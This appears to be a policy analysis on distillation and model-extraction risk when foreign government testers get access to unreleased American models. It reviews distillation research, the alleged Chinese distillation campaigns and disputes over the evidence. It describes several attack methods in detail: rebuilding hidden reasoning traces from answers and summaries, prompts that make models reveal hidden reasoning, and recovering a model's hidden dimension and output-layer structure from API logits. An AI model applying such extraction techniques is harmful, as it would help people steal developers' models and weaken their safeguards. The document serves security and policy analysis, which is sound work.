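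A strong student model may not need many of a teacher's examples. In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a Qwen2.5-32B model started from 1,300 seed samples and then improved by training on its own solutions. It roughly matched or beat students of the same size trained on thousands of distilled examples. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any examples of reasoning to copy. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards right answers and the model learns from its own attempts, and the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A laboratory that can do this would gain little from 1,000 of a rival's mathematics traces.

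A student that lacks the ability needs more examples. The 7-billion-weight students in the OpenThoughts project scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 after 114,000 examples, 60.7% after about a million and 69.0% after 1.2 million, although the examples were also better selected as their number grew. In chemistry, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that a student's score rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as the training set grew from 50,000 to 360,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. By contrast, *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (2026) found that gains from the first stage of training stopped after about a hundred samples on one narrow task, spotting fraud in a network of linked accounts or reviews. A small sample can therefore be enough for a narrow task or an ability the student nearly has,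 but the evidence that it can supply a broad new ability is much weaker.

The results also depend on the quality of the examples, and the best model does not always produce the best examples. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of their benchmarks. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers of agents and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its students averaged 11.9% on three benchmarks, against 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7. One possible reason is that OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) treats "teachability" as separate from a teacher's own skill and measures it by comparing teachers on identical tasks.

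The training examples don't have to be correct either. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set correct, and Guha and colleagues found no significant benefit from filtering out doubtful answers. A developer therefore can't treat a model's failed attempts as harmless. For agents, length was a better guide to which examples to keep. Raoof and colleagues got their best results by discarding runs with fewer than five turns.

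Student models perform much better when the outputs they train on include reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared students trained on full reasoning traces with students trained only on final answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen model scored 44.2% with the traces and 10.4% without. Part of that gap probably comes from the format, since a student trained on bare answers learns to reply without any working.

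A reasoning teacher can also help students with other kinds of writing. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared a reasoning teacher with another teacher of the same size, using very small students. The reasoning teacher's students gained 18.7 points in summary quality, while the other teacher's students gained 0.6, a gain that could be due to chance. The reasoning teacher had no advantage on the study's other tasks.

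### What the student does not get

Broad knowledge transfers poorly. The 1.2 million examples more than doubled the OpenThoughts student's average, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Gudibande and colleagues attribute their own result to the amount of data, because a model learns most of its facts in its original training, which can involve a thousand times more text than the imitation set. A test that asks about a few dangerous subjects would cover very little of what an American model knows, but it could still transfer much of the model's knowledge of those subjects, as the 6,000 narrow examples did with ChatGPT.

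A student model also needs many examples to learn long tasks that use tools. In the smaller experiments by Raoof and colleagues, training on 10,000 agent runs raised an 8-billion-weight student's average score on three benchmarks from 2.7% to 15.9%. A larger student trained on 100,000 runs still scored only 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a demanding test of command-line work. The choice of tasks mattered as much as the number. With 10,000 examples from each source of tasks, scores on a software-repair benchmark ranged from zero to about 32%.

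Students may also fail to learn a teacher's refusals. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that distilled models often lose the teacher's safety training, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they imitated more of ChatGPT. Both can be true because a student can copy refusals only if its training examples contain them. Outputs from a test with reduced safeguards would mostly show the model complying, so a student trained on them would learn to comply with dangerous requests as well as the skill to carry them out.

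A rival that uses distillation must still do the rest of the model-building itself. Helen Toner, who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation works only as part of a larger training process, in which it can let a developer speed up or skip some steps. She added that public evidence does not show how much it has contributed to China's progress, even though the alleged campaigns involved millions of exchanges.

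### Whether hiding the reasoning protects a model

If traces are so useful, a developer might hide them and return only an answer, perhaps with a short summary of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested this defense in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They used the outputs of an open reasoning model, whose traces anyone can read, to train a helper model to write a full trace from only a question, its answer and a summary. They then spent $173 putting about 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its traces, and had the helper write a plausible trace for each answer. They trained student models on these invented traces and GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

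They tried this with two open models as the source of the helper's training: DeepSeek-R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and a much weaker model distilled from it. The results below are for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| What the student trained on | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 |
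| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 |
| Rebuilt traces, helper trained on the weak model | 73.2 | 31.6 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| Rebuilt traces, helper trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| The same, without summaries | 71.8 | 41.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding traces does not stop people from stealing a model's reasoning ability. Their table supports a weaker conclusion. Training on rebuilt traces worked far better than training on answers or summaries alone, but answers and summaries had made the student worse than it was before training. A fairer comparison is with what the attacker could do without GPT-5.4 mini. Using R1's freely available traces, the student reached 43.7% on JEEBench, and adding data from 10,000 GPT-5.4 mini queries did not improve that score. On MATH500,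 the queries added 3.8 points. On a third benchmark, which tests programming, the student trained on rebuilt traces did no better than the untrained student.

Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the target is well ahead of any open model. The rows for the weak helper are closer to that case, and there the student gained 2.0 and 3.3 points. More queries would probably help. In a separate comparison, going from 5,000 to 15,000 queries raised the MATH500 score from 67.0% to 80.8%.

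They also used R1 as the target so they could compare rebuilt traces with the real ones. R1's real traces raised the student's JEEBench score by 15.4 points. Traces that the weak helper rebuilt from answers and summaries raised it by 8.0, about half as much. Without the summaries, the gain was 1.4 points. Hiding the traces therefore gave considerable protection, but much less when the attacker had summaries. The summaries made less difference when the helper was trained on R1's own traces.

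An attacker might instead try to make the model reveal its reasoning. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies prompts that ask a model to write out its reasoning in the visible answer and give it examples from another model to imitate. The paper tests only open-weight models because the large providers' terms forbid such extraction, so it does not measure how often the prompts would work on those providers' closed models. A developer that hides reasoning traces in a test should check whether such prompts make its own model reveal them.

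### Applying the results to a planned test

A developer can start by counting the complete worked examples the tester would receive, leaving out any that a paying customer could buy. Suppose the Chinese team that is worried about hospitals runs 100 hacking tasks 20 times each on an unreleased American model and keeps the records of all 2,000 runs. That would be a large test. AISI's July test of Mythos 5, for comparison, had 43 runs.

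The closest comparison is with Raoof and colleagues' experiments that used 10,000 runs. The hospital test would produce only 2,000, on 100 distinct tasks. Repeating tasks can still help. For mathematics and science questions, Guha and colleagues found that up to 16 answers to the same question taught about as much as new questions would. For agents, Raoof and colleagues found that scores leveled off when they repeated tasks to go from about 32,000 runs to 100,000. Their small student model also started with scores close to zero, so some of its gain may have come from learning to use a terminal at all, which a leading Chinese model can already do. The hospital test's 2,000 runs would probably do little to improve such a model's general ability as an agent.

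The larger danger is that a few runs give the rival's model an ability it did not have before. The developer can look for those runs in advance by giving the same 100 tasks to the best open-weight Chinese models. If they already solve 80, the runs that matter most are the 400 on the other 20 tasks. The rival may have stronger unreleased models, in which case this count is too high.

A developer can measure the transfer by running the distillation itself. It can generate the planned outputs with its own model, fine-tune an open-weight Chinese model on them, and compare that model's scores before and after on tasks that were not in the training set. Each of the 10,000-run trainings by Raoof and colleagues took 160 chip-hours. A larger student model would take more, but the cost would still be small for a company that trains leading models.

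## Comparing the estimate with the alleged Chinese distillation campaigns

In the hospital example, a Chinese team would leave with 2,000 recorded runs. American companies and officials say that Chinese AI companies have already collected millions of answers from American models without any testing agreement. If that is true, the campaigns suggest how much material a determined competitor gathers, which skills it wants, and how much it can get despite a ban. But the accusers hold most of the evidence, and some of their published claims are inconsistent with each other.

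### What American companies and officials allege

DeepSeek drew the first complaints. After it released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether it had trained the model on ChatGPT's outputs, according to a timeline on the programmers' site DEV Community. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China, alleging that DeepSeek had automatically collected outputs from OpenAI's models through outside services that disguised the source of the requests. Google also described distillation attempts in a 2026 threat report. Toner, who cited both documents in her Senate testimony, attributed the attempts to Chinese AI firms. Kyle Chan added in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that the campaigns OpenAI and Google found had used networks of accounts to hide their origin.

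Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) is the most detailed company report. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The average account made roughly 700 exchanges, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

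According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, reword answers on politically sensitive subjects so they would pass Chinese censorship, and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Moonshot sought a wide range of coding and agent skills, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

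In April, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On July 22, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot had released the week before. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence.

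On September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

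| Company | Exchanges with Claude (Anthropic, February) | Period (agencies, September) | Models that allegedly benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Since at least late 2024 | R1, V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Since at least mid-2025 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Late 2025 | M2 |
| Alibaba | No figure | Late 2025 | Qwen family |
| StepFun | No figure | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4 |
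| Z.AI | No figure | By mid-2026 | Not specified |

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies instead gave a rough volume for Z.AI of billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

### How the volumes compare with a test

An exchange is a smaller unit than a run. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it most likely means one request and the model's reply, and an agent makes a new request at every step of a task. If each of the hospital test's 2,000 runs took 20 steps, the team would collect 40,000 exchanges. That is more than a quarter of DeepSeek's alleged total, about 1% of Moonshot's and 0.3% of MiniMax's. At 75 steps per run, which a long hacking attempt could easily take, the test would match DeepSeek's alleged total.

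A large agent test would be far smaller than two of the alleged campaigns, but could be comparable to the third, DeepSeek's. That similarity is less alarming because 150,000 exchanges is a modest number by DeepSeek's standards. The company needed at least 264,000 verdicts from its own V3 model to build a single set of training data for a grader. The exchanges Anthropic counted were also spread over several purposes. However, they covered only Claude, and DeepSeek may have collected more from other American models.

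The two larger campaigns were bigger than any of the published experiments. OpenThoughts, the largest experiment described earlier, used 1.2 million examples, while MiniMax's campaign involved 13 million exchanges, so the experiments can't show how much MiniMax gained. The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples, because engineers discard much of what they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, kept 1,000 of about 59,000 traces.

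Some of the traffic may have been meant to collect new tasks. Anthropic says that distillers also ask a model to invent tens of thousands of them, which their own model then learns to solve through reinforcement learning. A safety tester would have little chance to do this, because testers bring their own tasks and the developer would notice requests to write new ones.

### What outsiders can check

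Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence. It compared network addresses and request metadata. In some cases, other firms had seen the same users on their services. Anthropic says it also traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of the MiniMax traffic against that company's published product plans.

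These methods are reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work. Anthropic published totals, a general description and one approximate example of a prompt, but no logs or list of accounts. It has good reasons to withhold these, since publishing them would teach distillers how to avoid detection and could expose innocent customers who used the same resellers. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the accused companies are its competitors and, in the same post, it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

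The total also depends on how Anthropic decided which exchanges were for distillation. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. That would break Anthropic's rules on who may use Claude, but an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug is not necessarily training a model. Anthropic says the traffic it counted differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus, but it has not published a breakdown that would let others judge how much of the 13 million exchanges was ordinary programming.

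Published Chinese research gives outsiders more to check. Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, with its findings published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Qwen model further. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. A third group, including researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents and trained a smaller model on them.

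These papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at a company the agencies named, openly trained models on American outputs, but they do not prove that the covert campaigns took place. The amounts of output they used are also far smaller than Anthropic's figures. The university project was similar in size to American academic experiments. Toner notes that such research is common and that most people in the field accept it if the resulting model does not compete commercially with its teacher model.

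Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, observed that the agencies' advisory has more detail than earlier official accusations. For each company, it names American models and the skills allegedly taken from them. But in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies do not explain how they know this. They may be relying on secret intelligence, information from American developers, or both.

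The agencies also go beyond the evidence they cite in one of their main conclusions, that distillation is the core of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the number of requests a company sends only measures its effort to collect data. Measuring how much the data improved a model would require comparing versions trained with and without it.

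The agencies also call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At list prices, the data would not have cost much. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so a billion tokens would cost $50,000 and ten billion $500,000. Most of the models on DeepSeek's list were cheaper. The agencies may mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data by itself, which could be far more, but they give no estimate.

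### The dates in DeepSeek's list

The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3.

| Period | American models on the list | DeepSeek releases |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o | V3 (December 2024) |
| January to March 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February) | R1 (January), V3 update (March) |
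| April to June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | R1 update (May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | V3.1 (August), V3.2 experimental version (September) |
| October to December 2025 | None | V3.2 (December) |

The table leaves out two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies probably mean small versions of GPT-4o or of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

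Later updates to DeepSeek's models explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for the R1 update of May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before that update, so it can have contributed little. If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, every model on the list came out early enough for DeepSeek to have used it in at least one release. But the agencies say the distilling for R1 and V3 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out. The advisory doesn't specify which versions the agencies mean, and describes R1 only as a model "released in early 2025".

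The list is weakest as an explanation of the original R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. Of its models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small version of GPT-4o were available in time, and none of these was a reasoning model. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to distill in late 2024. DeepSeek had also shown with R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason without examples to copy. *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, cites Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal *Nature* and judged that its reasoning methods did not depend on distilling OpenAI's models. The article dates the paper to September 2024, before R1 existed, but the paper appeared a year later.

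None of this clears DeepSeek, because the agencies may have sound evidence that it queried all these models even if they were careless in matching the models to its products. A developer could reasonably take the advisory as a sign that DeepSeek collected outputs from American models through 2025, but give little weight to the advisory's account of which model gained what.

Moonshot's list has an oddity too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with open weights, and using that is not evidence of unauthorised access.

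### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Fable 5

The case against Kimi K3 depends on the timing of events over a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported his reply along with objections from AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

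The window was probably longer than 15 days. The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*, online by June 13, describes a researcher's comparison of Fable 5 with two earlier Kimi models. Some people outside Anthropic therefore had the model at least a month before K3 launched. Temporary American export restrictions in June barred foreign users from Fable 5 for part of that month, but they might not have stopped a company already using resellers.

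Moonshot could also have done most of K3's training beforehand and fine-tuned it on Fable 5's outputs at the end. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips in the s1 experiment. K3 has nearly 90 times as many weights as the s1 student model, but a company with enough hardware could have fine-tuned it in days. Xian's timeline rules out Moonshot having built K3 from Fable 5's outputs alone, but Moonshot could still have used some of them.

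The agencies repeated the charge in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but they gave no amount. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, judged from K3's performance that it was "somewhat distilled", and his *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind the best closed models, and more likely six. His judgment about distillation is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and it does not identify which model K3 learned from. Technical tests can sometimes detect whether one model learned from another, but Kratsios presented no such result.

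### How Beijing and the companies replied

Chinese officials deny the accusations and defend the practice. China first responded directly to the K3 charge on July 27, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the Americans had no actual evidence and had ignored the short interval between the two models' release dates. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

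After the September advisory, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as Chan reported. The Commerce Ministry's longer statement, published in 金融界's *商务部新闻发言人就美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告答记者问* (2026), described distillation as a neutral technique by which models throughout the industry learn from one another. The ministry accused some American companies of abusing their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements, and promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, complained that the advisory provided no evidence.

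The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's questions about the advisory. Xian's July post was an employee's reply, not a formal statement from Moonshot.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting outputs from American models could in some cases be intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but was open to acting in cases of theft, though it made no concrete commitments.

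The charge of a double standard has some basis. According to Fortune, the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and the American company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent. But Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Critics in the United States have made a broader complaint about fairness. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes sceptics who pointed to Anthropic's own record on data, including a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models.

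Much of the argument is about which part of the conduct is wrong. According to *The Distillation Panic* (bayesiansapien, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because it combines training on other models' outputs, which every laboratory does, with the abuses of jailbreaking a model, using a false identity and breaking terms of service. The agencies partly agree, calling distillation itself a legitimate technique. Toner describes the alleged campaigns as breaches of contract. She adds that they might also count as acquiring trade secrets improperly if they let a company recreate a competitor's training data. Some of the experts who defended Moonshot argued that a model's output has no copyright, so nobody can steal it in that sense.

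### How much of China's progress distillation explains

An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a figure for how much distillation had contributed.

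Most of the named specialists are closer to the second view. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies use it and thought it gave them a clear boost, but warned against basing policy on the assumption that their advances rest solely on theft. Kyle Chan argued similarly, citing published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise.

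Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from leading models are a fairly efficient way to give a new model its first ability to reason, but doubts that losing access to them would slow Chinese laboratories much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for laboratories that rely on distillation, with a larger effect on independent laboratories than on large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

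Zvi judged that K3 was closer to the leading models in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model answers and reasons, than in pre-training, the initial training on a huge amount of text. Distillation could explain this pattern, because it is easiest to apply in post-training, but so could a shortage of chips, because pre-training needs a lot of computing power. Only the Chinese developers could distinguish between the two explanations, by training the same model with and without American outputs.

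Distillation's contribution to China's overall AI progress matters less for a decision about testing than for the debate over export controls, because distillation might explain only a small share of that progress and still transfer one dangerous skill that a Chinese model lacked. The comparison with open-weight Chinese models described earlier would help find such a skill.

### How Washington and the developers have responded

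Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share what they learn about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic also passes technical signs of such campaigns to cloud providers and the authorities. Toner had heard privately that company lawyers advise limiting what competitors share with each other, because such cooperation can break antitrust law. She asked the Justice Department to state clearly what it permits.

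The agencies advised American companies to watch for unusual accounts and patterns of use and to share what they learn. They also recommended that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. A developer that does this must make sure it never alters a government tester's answers. Secretly degraded answers could make a dangerous model look safe, and they would give the tester good reason to distrust every other result.

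The threats against Chinese companies have been harsher. In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent wrote that sanctions and placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List "will be on the table" when distillation crosses into theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explained that a listing would effectively cut a company off from American suppliers unless those suppliers obtained a licence. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and others had used restricted American chips illegally. The State Department told its posts abroad to draw attention to the alleged copying, according to a Fudan University commentary citing Reuters. By May, Lambert was warning that alarm over distillation was driving bills in Congress and an executive order that would affect American companies building on Chinese models.

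Analysts worried that punishment would end the AI talks. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Reuters in July, in a report carried by CTV News, that Chinese retaliation could wreck both the planned dialogue and the September summit. Both went ahead, even though the agencies published their advisory about two weeks before the summit. The two governments can evidently discuss AI safety while they argue about distillation, but it is much less certain that an American developer would give Chinese testers access to an unreleased model during that dispute.

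### What the campaigns mean for a government's testers

The agencies wrote that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered the campaigns or received the results. In April, Toner had urged American intelligence agencies to find out whether Beijing was helping the companies or coordinating their efforts. The advisory's summary includes neither claim. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

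Even so, a developer would be unwise to count on a Chinese government team to keep test outputs from Chinese companies. Beijing knew of the accusations by July at the latest, and it made no commitment in Chengdu to stop the practice. Chinese state institutions also have their own uses for the outputs of American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. According to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, a Reuters review that included this research covered more than 80 papers and patents. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation, according to the Reuters text published by MyJoyOnline. The cautious assumption is that anything a Chinese tester receives could reach both companies and the military.

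For a public model, this assumption changes little. Chinese companies allegedly obtained millions of answers without a testing agreement, from a developer that does not sell to China. For models on general sale, the paying-customer baseline should therefore include access that a rival gets unlawfully, since companies appear to have used such access on a large scale. A Chinese team that received 2,000 runs of Claude as customers see it would add very little to what Chinese companies could already collect, and it would be working on an account that Anthropic could identify and watch.

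The comparison changes for anything that resellers cannot supply. Mythos, which Anthropic restricts to approved organisations, does not appear in the agencies' lists for DeepSeek or Moonshot, and resellers have no obvious way to offer a model before its release. Full reasoning traces are also scarce. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly put effort into making Claude reconstruct its reasoning, so a tester given the original traces would have better material than the campaigns could get.

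MiniMax's quick change of target suggests how long a tester's head start from access shortly before release would last. If a company can redirect its collection to a new model within a day, the head start ends about a day after release. The developer could shorten it by holding the test closer to release, but would then have less time to fix whatever the testers found.

Anthropic's account of what the companies wanted also shows which tests need the most care. It repeatedly mentions coding, tool use and long tasks by agents, and a hacking test produces records of these skills. A test of whether a model gives biased answers or refuses dangerous requests produces much less of what the companies wanted.

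This comparison depends on how well American developers enforce their bans. If they close most of the false accounts and stop the resellers, the unlawful part of the baseline will shrink, and the outputs of an authorised test will become more valuable to a rival.

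## Working out what the outputs reveal about the model's design and weights

The alleged Chinese campaigns collected examples of what American models can do. A tester could also use outputs to measure the model itself. In 2024 two research teams showed that a customer could find the hidden dimension of an OpenAI model for less than $1,000. Developers have since changed their APIs, and what a tester could measure now depends mainly on whether the API returns probabilities or only text.

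### Why logits give away the hidden dimension

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, based their method on the step that produces the logits, in which a model multiplies its last list of numbers (the final hidden vector) by a table of weights. Call the table W, the output matrix. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns, where h is the hidden dimension. If a prompt produces the final hidden vector x, the logits are

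z = W x.

The prompt changes x but not W, so every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and h is 4,096, its 100,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. All the lists therefore lie in a space of at most h dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta made the same discovery at the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), and they call this space the model's image.

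In a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, prompts A, B and C produce the final hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1).

| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| door | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| key | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| gate | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

The logit of "gate" for prompt A, for example, is 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3. Someone outside the company would see only the last three columns. In every row, the logit for C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. The logits for any other prompt would also be some combination of those for A and B. With four tokens, up to four columns could be independent, but only two ever are, so the hidden dimension is two.

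Among thousands of prompts, a program can find such a pattern with singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that identifies the independent directions in a table of numbers and gives each a size, called its singular value. The three columns of toy logits have singular values of 9.05, 5.58 and 0. The number of values above zero is the hidden dimension, which is two here.

Real models round their numbers, so the surplus values come out tiny instead of zero, and the program looks for the steepest drop. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports a drop of fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th value in a small demonstration model with a hidden dimension of 64. The number of prompts has to exceed the hidden dimension. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, they saw no drop until they had sent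 more than 2,048 prompts.

Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and came within one of the published hidden dimension for five. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, has a published dimension of 768, but the method gave 757. They checked the weights and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. LayerNorm, a common way of rescaling hidden vectors before the last step, first subtracts each vector's average, which removes one dimension. A count that is one short therefore suggests that the model uses LayerNorm.

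APIs return probabilities or their logarithms, which give only the gaps between logits, but the gaps follow the same pattern. In the toy model, the logit for "gate" is 1 above the logit for "lock" for prompt A, 2 below it for B and 4 above it for C. The third gap is again twice the first minus the second (2 × 1 − (−2) = 4). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a full list of probabilities contains all the information in the final hidden vector.

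### What the same calculation gives of the weights

The decomposition also produces a version of the output matrix, W G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that mixes the columns of W. In the toy model, the logits for prompts A and B form such a version: (2, 1) for "lock", (1, 3) for "door", (3, 4) for "key" and (3, −1) for "gate". None of these rows matches the true one. But in both the true matrix and this version, the row for "key" is the sum of the rows for "lock" and "door", and the row for "gate" is twice "lock" minus "door". The calculation therefore recovers how the tokens' weights relate to one another, but not the weights themselves.

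Carlini and colleagues prove that outsiders can never determine W exactly for a transformer, the standard design for language models, however many queries they make. Different weights elsewhere in the model could compensate for a different W and produce identical outputs. They also show that the outputs contain enough information to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, but they had no efficient way to do this.

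Later work recovered more of the last layer from the shape the outputs form. The model rescales its hidden vectors so that they lie on a sphere or very close to one, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) fits an ellipsoid to a model's full log probabilities and uses it to calculate more of the output layer's parameters. All of this work concerns only the last layer and assumes that the model's owner returns a probability for every token.

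### What the two teams found in OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try their method on five of its commercial models. The method worked on all five, and OpenAI confirmed that each hidden dimension it found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
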